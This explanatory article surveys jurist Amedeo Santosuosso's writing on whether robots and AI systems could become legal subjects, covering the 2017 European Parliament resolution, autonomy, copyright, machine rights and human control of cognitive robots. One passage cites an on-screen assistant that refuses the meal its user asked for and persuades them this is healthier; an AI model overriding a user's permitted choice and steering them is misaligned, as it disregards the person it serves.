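# Amedeo Santosuosso on legal personhood and legal status for AI systems and robots

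## Santosuosso's work and what legal personhood means

Amedeo Santosuosso is an Italian jurist and former judge who writes on law, science and new technologies. He has considered whether robots and AI systems should legally remain things that people own and answer for, or whether some of them might become legal subjects, entities to which the law can attribute rights or duties. Italian and other European lawyers were already discussing this question when, in February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated autonomous machines.

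### Career and writings

Santosuosso took a law degree in Naples in 1972 and became a judge in 1978. IUSS Pavia's *Curriculum Vitae Amedeo Santosuosso* (2022) lists a first post at the juvenile court in Milan, more than twenty years as a labour judge, and a move in 2004 to the Milan Court of Appeal, with the presidency of its First Civil Chamber from 2014 until February 2019. According to *Amedeo Santosuosso*, the staff profile published by IUSS Pavia, the city's University School for Advanced Studies, Santosuosso taught law, science and new technologies at the University of Pavia from 2004 to 2022 and has held a fixed-term chair in philosophy of law at the School since October 2022. Santosuosso also co-founded the University of Pavia's European Centre for Law, Science and New Technologies in 2004, was its president until 2015, and then directed its research until it closed in 2023.

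Santosuosso has had two other roles relevant to AI. UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) lists Santosuosso as a member of this advisory body (COMEST) from 2018 to 2025. In 2021, Santosuosso was also an expert for the Italian government in the negotiations on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

Santosuosso came to the subject of robots through medical law. In the essay *Storie di vita e di tecnica viste da un… cyborg!* (2023), Santosuosso dates the beginning to the autumn of 1981, when three young activists awaiting trial in Milan's San Vittore prison went on hunger strike and the government proposed a law, never passed, to permit force-feeding. Santosuosso thought it obvious that only the person concerned may decide about their body, but many fellow judges worried more about prisoners using their bodies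 as a weapon against the state. A search of the legal literature turned up little except old theories, some of which left the matter entirely to morality. For the next three decades, most of Santosuosso's publications dealt with consent to treatment, genetics, the end of life and neuroscience.

Santosuosso's first listed publication on robots is "Robot e diritto: una prima ricognizione" ("Robots and law: a first survey"), written with C. Boscarato and F. Caroleo for an Italian civil-law journal in 2012. According to a Freedom of Research biography, Santosuosso also co-wrote a green paper on a legal framework for robotics in 2011–12, as part of the European project euRobotics. In 2014, "If the agent is not necessarily a human being" appeared in a Padua volume on genetics, robotics and punishment, and "Cognitive neuroscience, intelligent robots and the interplay human-machines" appeared in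 an Italian journal of legal philosophy. "The human rights of nonhuman artificial entities: an oxymoron?", published in a German yearbook of science and ethics in 2015, has the title that most directly concerns legal status. The textbook *Diritto, scienza, nuove tecnologie* was published in 2011, with a second edition in 2016. *Sistemi tecnologici, emozioni e regole*, an essay from about 2017 that distinguishes several dimensions of machine autonomy, draws repeatedly on the second edition.

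The later works are a 2017 chapter with B. Bottalico, which the curriculum vitae omits; the book *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto* (2020); a new version of the textbook with M. Tomasi (2021); and *Decidere con l'IA* ("Deciding with AI"), written with Giovanni Sartor, a scholar of AI and law, and still in press when IUSS Pavia's list of publications, *Amedeo Santosuosso* (2024), appeared in April 2024. The Italian *BioLaw Journal* published "About coevolution of humans and intelligent machines: preliminary notes" in 2021 and the essay with the hunger strike in 2023. The survey of 2012 and the essays of 2014 and 2015 came before the European Parliament's resolution, so they cannot be read as judgments on the electronic person as Parliament described it.

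### Legal subjects and legal persons

Morotti's *Una soggettività a geometrie variabili per lo statuto giuridico dei robot* starts from the usual Italian definition, in which a legal subject is a centre to which the law can attribute rights and duties. The definition doesn't require any mental capacity. Attribution means only that the right or duty belongs to that subject. For example, when a director signs a loan for a company, the debt belongs to the company and not to the director.

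Legal capacity is the ability to hold such rights and duties. Under Article 1 of the Italian Civil Code, a human being acquires it at birth. Capacity to act, the power to exercise rights and take on obligations by one's own decisions, normally comes at eighteen under Article 2. Even among humans, then, holding a right does not depend on understanding it. A newborn can own a house, for example, but an adult has to act in the child's name to sell it.

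Italian lawyers also distinguish two things that English speakers tend to group together as "legal personality". *Soggettività* is the quality of being a legal subject. As Morotti explains, any organisation has it once it is distinct from its members. *Personalità* is a further status for bodies that obtain state recognition and for commercial companies entered in the business register. Its main effect is to separate the organisation's assets fully from those of its members, who are liable for its debts only up to what they contributed. An association without *personalità* is still a legal subject, but its members may have to pay its debts, to a degree that varies with the type of body.

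Morotti concludes from this that deciding who pays for damage does not settle who counts as a legal subject, or vice versa. If members can be liable for the debts of an association that is itself a legal subject, then a robot's lack of money does not rule it out as one. A victim's need for compensation also does not require creating a new legal subject, since a producer, an insurer or a public fund can pay.

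In English-language debate, "legal personhood" usually means the status of a legal subject with its own rights and duties. Humans have it, and so do companies, although a company is not thought to have a mind. Morotti sets out jurists' rival explanations of this. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the leading German jurist of the early nineteenth century, held that only humans are truly subjects, but that a legislator may treat an organisation as if it were a person. Otto von Gierke answered that organisations are real entities with a life and a will of their own. For Hans Kelsen, in the twentieth century, "legal person" was shorthand for a set of rules about relations between individuals. Of these views, only Gierke's requires a company to have anything like a will, and even that is a collective will that comes from human beings.

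The comparison with robots is difficult because all these theories, Morotti argues, keep the human being at the centre. The law recognises a company because it allows its members to act as one towards outsiders and to pursue aims that none of them could reach alone. A robot has no members and is not an organisation even in a loose sense. Morotti calls AI systems "non-human individualities", which fit neither of the two existing kinds of legal subject. The example of companies shows that a legal subject can lack a mind, but it gives no reason to make a machine a legal subject.

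In *I robot possono avere diritti?*, Celotto (2019), a constitutional lawyer in Rome, takes a more relaxed view, arguing that rights are whatever a legal order confers, that legal orders already confer them on non-humans, and that a single line of statute would be enough to do the same for machines. The two positions are compatible, because Celotto describes what a legislature has the power to do, while Morotti asks what would justify it. Morotti also sees the narrowness of the existing categories as a reason to work out a new model of the legal subject.

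Legal personhood can also be granted in part. Celotto gives the example of companies, which can own property, go to court and invoke freedom of expression, but have no right to life, to health or to marry, because those rights presuppose a human body. A legislature could in principle give a machine far fewer rights and duties, perhaps only the ability to hold a sum of money and the duty to pay compensation from it.

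Celotto overlooks this in the example of a self-driving car. Celotto suggests that as such cars become less dependent on their owners, users, makers and programmers, it may become easier to put the insurance policy in the car's name. The car would then need a bank account to pay the premiums and receive its earnings. Once it owned property, in Celotto's account, it would also gain personal liberty, freedom of movement, political rights and a duty to pay tax. The early steps are plausible enough as legal engineering. The later ones do not follow, because companies have long held bank accounts and paid tax without gaining the right to vote.

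### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017, covers care robots, drones, employment and data protection, but Parliament chose to start with civil liability, the duty to compensate for damage. The preamble argues that some robots can learn from experience and take "quasi-independent decisions", and that the more autonomous robots are, the less they resemble simple tools. Under existing law, robots themselves cannot be liable. Fault-based rules apply when the harm can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it, and in some cases a producer or owner is liable without fault. Under the 1985 product liability directive, however, the victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A robot that learns from its own experience may cause harm that nobody could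 foresee, and Parliament concluded that the traditional rules might then fail to identify anyone who must pay. It added that autonomy "ultimately" raises the question of whether robots need a new legal category.

Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation on legal questions in robotics and AI foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, along with non-binding instruments such as codes of conduct. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament to request such a proposal but not to make the law itself. EU Reporter noted that the Commission could refuse but had to give reasons. It reported the vote as 396 in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions, whereas the online summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451, 138 and 20.

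The electronic person appears in paragraph 59. There Parliament called on the Commission, when assessing the impact of a future law, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions", and gave six examples:

- (a) compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, which producers or owners would take out much as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund that would do more than cover damage left uninsured;
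- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who pay into such a fund or jointly take out insurance;
- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee when a robot goes on the market and regular payments during its lifetime;
- (e) an individual registration number in a Union register, through which anyone dealing with a robot could find out about its fund, the contributors and the limits on liability for damage to property;
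- (f) a specific legal status for robots.

The first five options leave the robot as an object and arrange for people and companies to pay. Only the last would change the robot's legal status, and Parliament hedged it heavily. It would create the status "in the long run" for "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots", without defining sophistication, and would make those robots responsible for making good any damage they cause. A second part, introduced by "possibly", would apply electronic personality where robots take autonomous decisions or otherwise deal independently with third parties. This might include a machine that negotiates and concludes contracts, a case the preamble mentions. The option gives robots no rights and does not say where the money for compensation would come from, although the funds and register in the other options suggest one answer.

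The scope is narrower than later discussion of AI might suggest. Parliament wanted the Commission to consider "at least a minor physical support" as one of the characteristics of a smart robot. By that description, a purely digital system, such as a market trading program, would fall outside the category. The ability to learn was an optional criterion.

Celotto overstates the text in describing Parliament as hoping for the creation of this status and as having grasped that robots need a form of responsibility of their own. In paragraph 59, Parliament requests only that this option be studied alongside five others, and in paragraph 56 it had noted that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". Paragraph 56 also links a robot's autonomy to human responsibility. Once the parties ultimately responsible are known, their liability should be proportional to the instructions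 they gave the robot and to its degree of autonomy, so that the longer a robot's training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer.

The Commission replied with a paper on 16 May 2017. According to the National Law Review, the paper announced initiatives on product liability and safety, certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding.

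## When a machine is more than a product

Santosuosso approaches legal status by first classifying the machine. *Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides he and Barbara Bottalico prepared for a talk in Munich, gives two legal labels for robots: thing or product, and non-human agent. Bottalico is a lawyer who worked with Santosuosso at the Pavia centre. The slides are dated 20 June, without a year. They cite works from 2015 and do not mention the European Parliament's resolution, so "e-personhood" on one slide does not necessarily refer to Parliament's electronic person.

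### Things and non-human agents

The chart in these slides defines a thing as "any tangible movable item", apart from water, gas, electricity and goods sold by authority of law. The wording follows the EU's 1999 directive on the sale of consumer goods. Santosuosso and Bottalico list that directive among the laws on robots as products, together with the 2001 directive on general product safety and the 2006 directive on machinery. The machinery directive places duties on the people and companies that manufacture machines. Before putting a machine on the market, they have to meet health and safety requirements, compile a technical file, follow a conformity assessment procedure, sign a declaration and mark the machine.

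A non-human agent is an entity able to act, whose actions lawyers consider for purposes of legal responsibility. The chart then lists market rules and consumer protection, intellectual property, security standards, data protection, non-contractual liability (the duty to pay for harm where no contract exists), criminal law and e-personhood. The first four fit the product best, because they regulate how people make, sell and use it. Liability, criminal law and e-personhood fit the agent, because its definition depends on responsibility. Intellectual property belongs with both, because Santosuosso and Bottalico consider robots both as objects it protects and as possible holders of intellectual property rights.

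E-personhood comes last in the list, without a definition or a recommendation. It is one possible legal consequence of treating a robot as an agent, but the law can treat something as an agent without granting it personhood. If a dog bites a visitor, for example, a court examines what the dog did, and the owner pays.

The two labels do not cover every case. Santosuosso and Bottalico define autonomous systems as artificial agents, including purely digital software, that can decide and operate without human direction. A trading program is not tangible, so it falls outside their definition of a thing, although its owner treats it as property.

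### Three dimensions of autonomy

The chart does not specify which machines act in the relevant sense. Many people would answer that the autonomous ones do, which is ambiguous because researchers use "autonomy" for three different things. Santosuosso takes this observation from Giovanni Sartor and the computer scientist Andrea Omicini.

Autonomy can mean independence, the ability to carry out a task without outside direction. The US Defense Science Board used the word in roughly this sense in 2012, for systems that govern themselves "within programmed boundaries". Autonomy can also mean cognitive skill, especially the ability to gain new knowledge from the environment. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, call an agent autonomous if it learns what it can to make up for partial or mistaken prior knowledge.

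The remaining dimension is cognitive architecture, the way a system works inside. A system is autonomous in this sense if it takes stimuli into its own cognitive structures and changes its internal states accordingly, rather than merely reacting. Santosuosso and Bottalico divide architecture into teleonomy (being directed to a purpose), adaptiveness (changing internal states to respond better to challenges) and teleology (having representations of the environment and of goals, and finding suitable means to those goals). A thermostat has teleonomy, since it is designed to reach a set temperature, but it has no representation of the room from which to plan.

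Santosuosso calls the three dimensions "orthogonal", meaning that a system can be high on one and low on another. A landmine, for example, is highly independent because, once laid, it explodes without further orders when a person or vehicle passes over it, and it remains dangerous long after the fighting has ended. But its cognitive skills are minimal, because it can distinguish only two states, pressure below a threshold and pressure above it, and has one fixed response to each.

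A facial recognition system at the entrance to a military site has the opposite profile. It weighs many features to identify a visitor, including some that people would not ordinarily notice. A human guard then decides what to do, so Santosuosso puts the system's independence in that final decision at zero. Santosuosso and Bottalico make the same point with a targeting system. It follows the target, calculates trajectories and proposes the action most likely to succeed, but an operator has to press the "fire" button.

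These examples show why a single scale of autonomy cannot settle legal status. Suppose a legislature gave some status to every machine above a certain level. The landmine would qualify before the facial recognition system if the legislature measured independence, but after it if the legislature measured cognitive skill. Adding the two scores would not help much, because both machines might get the same middling total, although the landmine kills without anyone's decision and the facial recognition system advises a guard. The legislature would also have to decide how much weight to give each dimension, and nothing about the machines determines that.

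Santosuosso and Bottalico nevertheless reproduce a one-dimensional "A.I. scale" from a 2009 European research agenda for robotics. Its levels are tele-operated, autonomous, cognitive, learning, decision-making and adaptive, in that order. The facial recognition system has no clear place on the scale because it has high cognitive skill but does not act alone.

The dimensions are more useful for working out who should answer for harm, but even that requires looking beyond the machine. Santosuosso points out that every technological system belongs to a "sociotechnical system", a combination of people, devices and organisations, and that questions about autonomy arise for each component and for the whole. With an aircraft's anti-collision system, the questions are whether it detected the object, whether the pilot or device at the other end received the warning, and whether the whole system worked.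 For Santosuosso and Bottalico, the crucial point is whether a human is still "in the loop".

Suppose the facial recognition system wrongly matches a visitor to a wanted person and the guard detains them. The fault may lie with the software's developer, a guard who ignored obvious differences, or a commander whose rules left no time to check. A different person is responsible in each case, even though the machine is equally autonomous in all three.

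### From physical action to information processing

Ryan Calo, an American law professor, linked being a robot to having a body. In a 2015 passage that Santosuosso and Bottalico quote, he argued that a technology does not act "merely by providing information in an intelligible format". He described a robot in the fullest sense as a physical object that can exert itself physically, though he presented this as a continuum.

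Santosuosso and Bottalico reply with speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how people do things by speaking. A promise, for instance, creates an obligation. They accept that doing something with words differs from doing it physically, but they reject the idea that words are by definition different in kind from actions.

This also applies to software, as in Morotti's example of an AI system that decides to buy or sell 100 shares at a certain price and moment without consulting its user. The trade changes who owns the shares without any physical object having to move, and Morotti notes that nobody could have such trades declared invalid just because one party was not human. Santosuosso describes a less obvious case, an on-screen assistant that will not make the meal its user asked for and persuades them that this is better for their health.

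The reply is a good argument against strictly requiring a body, although Calo's continuum already leaves some room for software. It is less helpful for deciding whose act the share trade is. A promise binds the speaker because social and legal rules give the words that effect, and rules can just as well attribute a program's order to the account holder.

Santosuosso and Bottalico end the talk by concluding that the "umbrella concept" is shifting from action to the ability to process and analyse information. They lead up to this conclusion by discussing big data analytics and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that aimed to understand the brain and ultimately emulate its computational capabilities. Their 2017 chapter *Autonomous Systems and the Law*, in the collection *Robotics, Autonomics, and the Law*, has the same subtitle as the talk, "Why Intelligence Matters".

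Information processing has a clear advantage as a way to define the field, because it includes the purely digital systems that Parliament's resolution would leave out. But it would be a weak test of legal status, because it would rank the facial recognition system far above the landmine even though the system makes no final decision.

Santosuosso and Bottalico warn that a broad definition covers many kinds of technological agent but does not imply that the same regulations should apply to all of them. Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics*, a position paper on the resolution, goes further and argues that robots have so little in common that a single body of rules for all of them is impossible, and that different classes of device need different rules.

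Santosuosso's examples of "autonomous systems" include the space probe Philae, exoskeletons that help people with severe motor difficulties to walk, robots that paint cars, delivery drones, armed drones and surgical robots. Santosuosso describes them all as tools that can greatly improve human lives under human control. The remark comes from a discussion of people's fears about technology, so it doesn't settle the question of legal status, but it does show that Santosuosso saw no contradiction in calling the same machine both autonomous and a tool.

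### Who owns a work made by a machine

The question of whether a robot is a thing or an agent also arises in copyright, where no injury is involved. Santosuosso and Bottalico first treat the robot as an object whose code, preparatory materials and design copyright can protect. Anyone who wants to develop its software further needs permission from the original programmer or right holder. They then ask what happens when an intelligent agent generates a work autonomously instead of helping a person create one. Because EU copyright protects only an author's own intellectual creation, they also ask whether such agents can be creative.

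If the robot is "in fact the author or the inventor", they see four candidates for the rights:

- the computer programmer;
- the user;
- the intelligent agent itself;
- the investor, meaning the owner or whoever contributed money and logistical support.

Santosuosso and Bottalico leave open who should hold the rights. The programmer, the user and the investor are already legal subjects, so the law could give the rights to any of them without changing the machine's status. Only a right held by the agent itself would require it to become a legal subject. A machine could therefore produce a work with no human author in any ordinary sense and remain a thing in law. Morotti prefers a solution of this kind, in which the moral rights in a robot's works, such as the right to be named as author, go to the person who has the robot at their disposal. There may also be no copyright for anyone to own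 if the work is no person's intellectual creation, a possibility the list omits.

### The survey of 2012 and the essay on non-human agents

Later scholars cite Santosuosso's 2012 survey of robots and law on narrower points than legal status. Stradella (2019), in *La regolazione della Robotica e dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, cites it on liability for neuro-prostheses, artificial limbs and other devices linked to the nervous system, which may injure the wearer or other people. Stradella gives the example of Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian with an advanced artificial arm who died in a car accident. It was impossible to tell whether the arm had played a part. Stradella thinks such cases require lawyers to rethink civil liability and consider the degree of autonomy in the interaction between technology and human behaviour.

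The wearer of a prosthesis is a human being and therefore already a legal subject, so the only problem here is liability. Stradella contrasts such people with robots and finds the hypothesis that robots could be legal subjects hard to entertain. This is Stradella's own judgment and is not attributed to the survey.

Morotti cites the survey twice, first to support a description of AI systems as complex computer systems with typically human features, such as perception and decision-making. The second citation comes where Morotti proposes to place robots between things and legal subjects. The footnote is attached to the Latin word for things, *res*, not to the proposal, so it is no evidence that the survey's three authors wanted an intermediate status.

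*Robots, market and civil liability*, a conference paper from the same year (Santosuosso, Boscarato and colleagues, 2012), deals with similar practical matters. It begins with the expectation that artificial systems will match and exceed human capabilities within a few decades, the point often called the singularity. Yet its first legal questions are which market standards should apply to robots and what safety requirements robots should meet, and both belong on the product side of the Munich chart. By about 2017, Santosuosso was more sceptical of the singularity and treated it as speculation about the future.

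The title of the essay "If the agent is not necessarily a human being" is closer to the other side of the chart. The essay appeared in *Genetics, Robotics, Law, Punishment* (2015), a collection on how the law, especially criminal law, should deal with the two technologies. The publisher lists "non-human agents and liability issues" among the book's topics, which fits the later definition of a non-human agent, since that also concerns responsibility. But the publisher doesn't attribute any view on legal status to Santosuosso, and one can call a machine an agent without wanting it to have rights or duties of its own.

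### Why autonomy may not be enough

The Pisa jurists Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, argue that autonomy does not by itself turn an object into a legal subject. They distinguish ontological reasons for giving a machine legal status, which are based on what the machine is, from functional reasons, which are based on the useful results of treating it as a subject. In their view, no ontological reason applies to present machines.

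Bertolini and Episcopo's argument depends on a distinction between weak and strong autonomy. A system with weak autonomy can choose, without supervision, among different ways of performing a task, while one with strong autonomy can freely decide on an end and coordinate its actions towards it. They hold that even a robot that learns has only weak autonomy, because humans set its goals. This distinction differs from the three dimensions that Santosuosso uses, because a robot might work alone, learn quickly and represent its goals in detail even though somebody else set them.

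The premise about goals is easiest to accept for a machine with one well-defined task. It is harder to apply when a user gives a vague instruction and the system works out its own intermediate goals. Bertolini and Episcopo have a stronger argument that does not depend on this premise. Employees are as autonomous as their employers, yet the law can make an employer pay for damage an employee causes. A machine's autonomy is therefore no obstacle to holding a person or company liable for damage the machine causes. When a learning machine behaves unpredictably, Bertolini and Episcopo would treat its training as part of product development and keep it off the market until it was safe.

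They also question whether a machine can "act" in the legal sense. Continental lawyers distinguish facts, which have legal effects whether or not anyone intended them, from acts, which require intention. If a robot has no intentions, the damage it does is only a fact. Even if it could perform legal acts, such as making a contract, the effects could pass to the person it worked for, as they do when a human representative signs for someone else. Santosuosso and Bottalico do not specify in their definition of a non-human agent whether acting requires intention.

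Morotti draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the ability to act. Since the most advanced systems already conclude transactions in ways that their users did not foresee, Morotti would recognise them as limited legal subjects, able to perform legal acts concerning property but unable to hold rights. Bertolini and Episcopo reject any category between subject and object, arguing that an entity either can hold rights or can only be the object of other people's rights. Morotti anticipates the objection and answers that lawyers modelled legal capacity on human beings and have changed the concept many times.

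The practical difference is smaller than it looks. Morotti's robot could sell a car but could not own the car or the money, so the results of the sale would belong to its user, much as they would if the robot were treated like a representative, as in Bertolini and Episcopo's comparison.

Bertolini and Episcopo attack the claim that a sufficiently autonomous machine must be a legal subject, but that claim appears in neither the Munich slides nor Santosuosso's Italian essay. They do think that a legislature could grant legal personhood to a specific class of machines for a specific purpose. For example, it could grant personhood to software agents on capital markets, which would then be listed on a register showing the limits of their permitted tasks and whom they represent. The justification would be mainly the needs of that market, and much less the software's autonomy.

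## Consciousness, cognition and rights for artificial entities

Autonomy describes how a machine operates, and a machine could be highly autonomous without anything mattering to it. People who want to base rights on a quality of the machine therefore often turn to consciousness or cognition. Consciousness here means having experiences, such as pain. Cognition means perceiving, learning and reasoning, which engineers can test from the outside.

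The difference between reasoning and suffering matters because many rights protect their holder from harm, and mistreatment may not harm a program that reasons well but cannot suffer. In *Who Has Rights?*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds it plausible that the ability to reason and talk is not enough for rights, though he accepts that others disagree. He gives the example of his laptop, which can talk and perhaps reason but has no rights. He finds it much harder to see how anyone could justify disregarding an AI that could suffer.

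### Human rights for non-humans

Santosuosso raised the question of rights most directly in *The human rights of nonhuman artificial entities* (2014, though he later cites it as 2015). In the subtitle, he asks whether the phrase is an oxymoron. It looks like one because human rights are usually understood as the rights people have simply because they are human. On that definition, an artificial entity cannot have human rights, whatever it is able to do.

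The essay runs to 36 pages, but its index entry has no abstract, and Santosuosso does not restate its argument in the later articles that cite it. The title and citations do not show which rights he considered, what role consciousness played in his argument, or how he answered his own question.

Santosuosso's citations of the essay give some idea of its subject matter. In *About coevolution of humans and intelligent machines* (2021), he refers readers to it on the relations between humans and other animals in ethics and law, so it evidently dealt with animals as well as machines. In *L'evoluzione degli esseri umani e delle tecnologie* (2025), he cites it after remarking that people will have to adapt to a world in which human reason is not the only way of knowing reality. That remark is about cognition and is far from a claim that machines have rights.

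The question was unusual. Even in 2024, Carpentier observed in *Which Rights?*, a comment on another scholar's article about robot rights, that much of the literature on AI and human rights treats AI as a threat to those rights rather than as a possible holder of them.

Positive law already offers one way to resolve the apparent contradiction of human rights for non-humans. The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of every "natural or legal person", so companies hold at least one human right. A legislature could extend such a right to a machine, but it would still need a reason to do so.

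A more ambitious answer would base human rights on a quality that humans have and machines might acquire, such as consciousness or reason. But if rights depended on reasoning ability, a newborn or a person with severe dementia might have a weaker claim than a capable machine. Fasel, in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, accepts that fears for human rights are justified and sees the main threat as the common practice of basing AI's entitlements on its individual characteristics.

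One could also keep human rights tied to humanity but deny that "human" has a fixed meaning. Santosuosso's later essays contain ideas that could support this answer, although he does not use them there to argue for machine rights.

### The human being after Darwin

In the 2023 essay that begins with the hunger strike, Santosuosso tries to define biolaw, the branch of law that deals with matters such as medical treatment and the human body. He reasons that if biolaw is the law that concerns humans in their humanity, then all law is biolaw, because all law regulates how humans live together. Even patent law, which seems remote from biolaw, becomes part of it when somebody wants to patent a part of the human body. He concludes that biolaw has a movable boundary that depends on historical circumstances, social change and what people become sensitive to.

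Moving the boundary of a field of law does not by itself change who can hold rights. Lawyers could study care robots as part of biolaw and still treat them as products.

Santosuosso then argues that the human being at the centre of the field is not fixed either. After Darwin, he writes, nobody can think of the human as something created once and for all. He illustrates this with conversations, taken from a historical novel by Harry Thompson, between Darwin and Robert FitzRoy, captain of the *Beagle*. Both men were Christians, and both wondered whether the inhabitants of Tierra del Fuego were human, because they were so unlike the Europeans on whom the two had based their idea of humanity.

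The story is a good warning against defining humanity by the people around us, but it is weaker as evidence that the category of human changes. Anyone who doubted that the Fuegians were human was mistaken, and correcting that mistake did not require a new concept of the human, whereas counting a robot as human would.

Santosuosso agrees with the philosopher Carlo Sini that humanity has never been untouched by technology. He thinks present-day people resemble the dictionary definition of a cyborg, a person whose bodily functions are aided by or depend on a mechanical or electronic device. Someone with a pacemaker fits this definition but, like someone with a prosthesis, is already a legal subject. The cyborg therefore broadens the idea of what a human can be without changing the legal status of a separate machine.

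In his 2021 article, Santosuosso places humans, other animals and intelligent machines in the same "ecological niche". He relies on niche construction theory, according to which organisms alter their environment and thereby change the selective pressures on them. Humans alter theirs with machines and laws, among other things. He gives the example of industrial robots, which factories used to keep in closed areas because they were dangerous and which now work alongside people.

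He also asks whether machines could develop their own self-control. The idea comes from a hypothesis, set out by Richard Wrangham, that humans domesticated themselves through selection against aggression. Other researchers prefer to explain this by selection for self-control and social motivation, and Santosuosso leaves the dispute open.

Santosuosso compares two views of the future of machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose emotions, desires and sense of selfhood cannot easily be separated from the rest. Santosuosso reasons that, on this view, machines lacking these things could not conceivably develop self-control. The other view, that machines will surpass humans and keep improving themselves, seems to allow that they could.

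Santosuosso argues that humans and machines are already too closely connected for machines to evolve completely independently. He expects humans to coevolve with the machines they create, to control them through social, ethical and legal rules, and to develop self-control as cyborgs. Machines take part in this process, but humans apply the law to them, and he assigns the "higher responsibilities" to humans.

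Coevolution is a poor basis for rights. Humans have changed wheat by farming it, and farming has changed humans, yet wheat is still property. Santosuosso does not draw a conclusion about rights from coevolution. In 2023 he described it as a call to take responsibility for human choices, with no guarantee that things will turn out well.

### Cognitive robots and the control of purposes

The 2025 essay is a three-page piece in an issue marking ten years of the *BioLaw Journal*. Santosuosso uses the example of the cognitive robot, a machine for care work or factories that combines a physical body with AI able to perceive, learn and interact with people. The robot collects data from its surroundings through sensors and extracts information from that data. It also exchanges data with other computer systems, for instance to identify a patient by facial recognition, and talks with people using generative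 AI. Much of the processing may happen on several servers in different locations rather than inside the robot.

A footnote mentions a scientific collaboration between Santosuosso's research centre at IUSS Pavia and Oversonic, which makes the robot RoBee. The collaboration explains his interest in cognitive robots, but the footnote does not describe its methods or results, so it is not evidence of how well anyone can control such robots. He also credits his work with Sartor on *Decidere con l'IA* (2024).

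Santosuosso argues that no human can process so much data in real time or check in detail how the robot processes it. This makes him impatient with formulas such as "human-centred AI" and "human in the loop", the idea that a person should take part in every decision. He shares the wish behind them but compares their use to exorcism, because without an account of the technical and organisational steps needed, they mainly reassure people. He wants to know where the loop begins and ends, what position the human has in it, and what powers the human has when they disagree with the machine.

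Suppose a care robot advises against helping a patient out of bed because it calculates a high risk of a fall, but the nurse thinks the patient should walk. The nurse is in the loop but has little control if they cannot see what the advice is based on, or if the hospital treats every departure from it as misconduct.

Santosuosso proposes moving human control from the data to the purposes. In 2023 he wrote that putting a human in the loop of a cognitive robot was "impossible or useless", and that the phrase "human in the loop" was symbolic or, more precisely, expressed a purpose that the makers meant to give the machine. By 2025 he argues that, to be more than a symbol, the phrase has to mean an effective ability to control the purposes the system pursues, alone or with humans, and the resulting side effects. This requires people to define the purposes and check that the machine keeps to them.

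This standard is more workable because people often control things they could not calculate themselves. A hospital can require a robot to stop whenever it meets unexpected resistance from a patient's body, without anyone following each computation. The standard is harder to apply to a broad purpose such as "look after this patient", where safety and independence may conflict and the robot has to weigh them.

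Santosuosso rules out having another artificial system do the checking, since that would replace the human again and enlarge the problem. He writes that something different is needed but does not design it. His objection is strongest when the second system is as complex as the first. A simple automatic limit on a robot's speed or force avoids this problem because people can understand and test it.

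Santosuosso comes closest to proposing a mechanism with "redress by design", an idea he takes from Stefano Quintarelli (whom the essay calls Sergio). Developers would build in backup systems and alternative assessment procedures from the start, so that people could detect and correct a wrong decision about a particular person even when the system works exactly as its designers intended. Santosuosso agrees with Quintarelli that the EU's AI Act is weak on this point, and he also finds no mechanism in it against automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's prediction. The Act does require that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this bias, but awareness alone may not do much to help a busy overseer, such as a nurse with twenty patients.

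The rest of the essay is about people. Santosuosso thinks humans cannot remain at the centre if they stay as they are while machines improve. He hopes people will extend their abilities by combining them with those of machines, and fears they will instead lose their skills and be replaced by machines at work and in society. Individual enhancement alone would lead to new discrimination, so he calls for public discussion of how and within what limits to use AI in decisions, and for investment in education, including the training of judges.

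Santosuosso does not mention legal personhood, electronic persons or rights for robots. He asks who the *soggetto* of the transformation will be, meaning what kind of human will emerge from it, although Italian lawyers also use the word for a legal subject. He describes the collaboration between humans and machines as unequal in nature and degree, which leaves open whether machines should have a legal status.

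### Consciousness and unease

Santosuosso comes closest to discussing machine consciousness in a footnote to *Sistemi tecnologici, emozioni e regole*. He recalls giving a cautious talk at an international meeting in Zurich on whether something comparable to consciousness might emerge in technological systems. A philosopher of law, troubled by this, replied that he was not an expert in robotics and law and did not want to become one in any way.

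The footnote shows that Santosuosso thought the possibility worth presenting to other scholars, but not how likely he considered it, how anyone would recognise such a thing, or whether he thought rights would follow. In the essay he is interested in resistance to new technology, and he tells the story as an example of it.

Santosuosso thinks better information does not remove this unease. He cites a European survey in which countries whose citizens were better informed about science also tended to be more innovative, while feeling informed had no comparably strong link with thinking that science was good for society. He explains the unease with Freud's idea of the uncanny, as Paola Belloli applies it to technology. On this account, a thing disturbs people less because it is strange than because it is familiar and brings back something they had repressed. A machine can have this effect without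 a human shape. Belloli's example is Samantha, the bodiless operating system in the film *Her*, who reasons and forms relationships much as a person does. A machine that seemed conscious would presumably be disturbing for the same reason.

Santosuosso advises legislators and judges to take account of these emotions, which he thinks play a larger part in technology than in most areas of law. He writes that when people are known to find something disturbing, it is prudent not to force their opposing reactions. He still thinks lawmakers should first choose on a scientific and rational basis, then review the choice at fixed dates, so that criticism and rejection can improve the rules without blocking necessary decisions.

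Santosuosso's own experience suggests that some unease about new technology passes. When the first word processors reached the Milan courts in the mid-1980s, he was among the first judges to use one, while colleagues feared the machines would end creativity in their work. He considers that fear unfounded.

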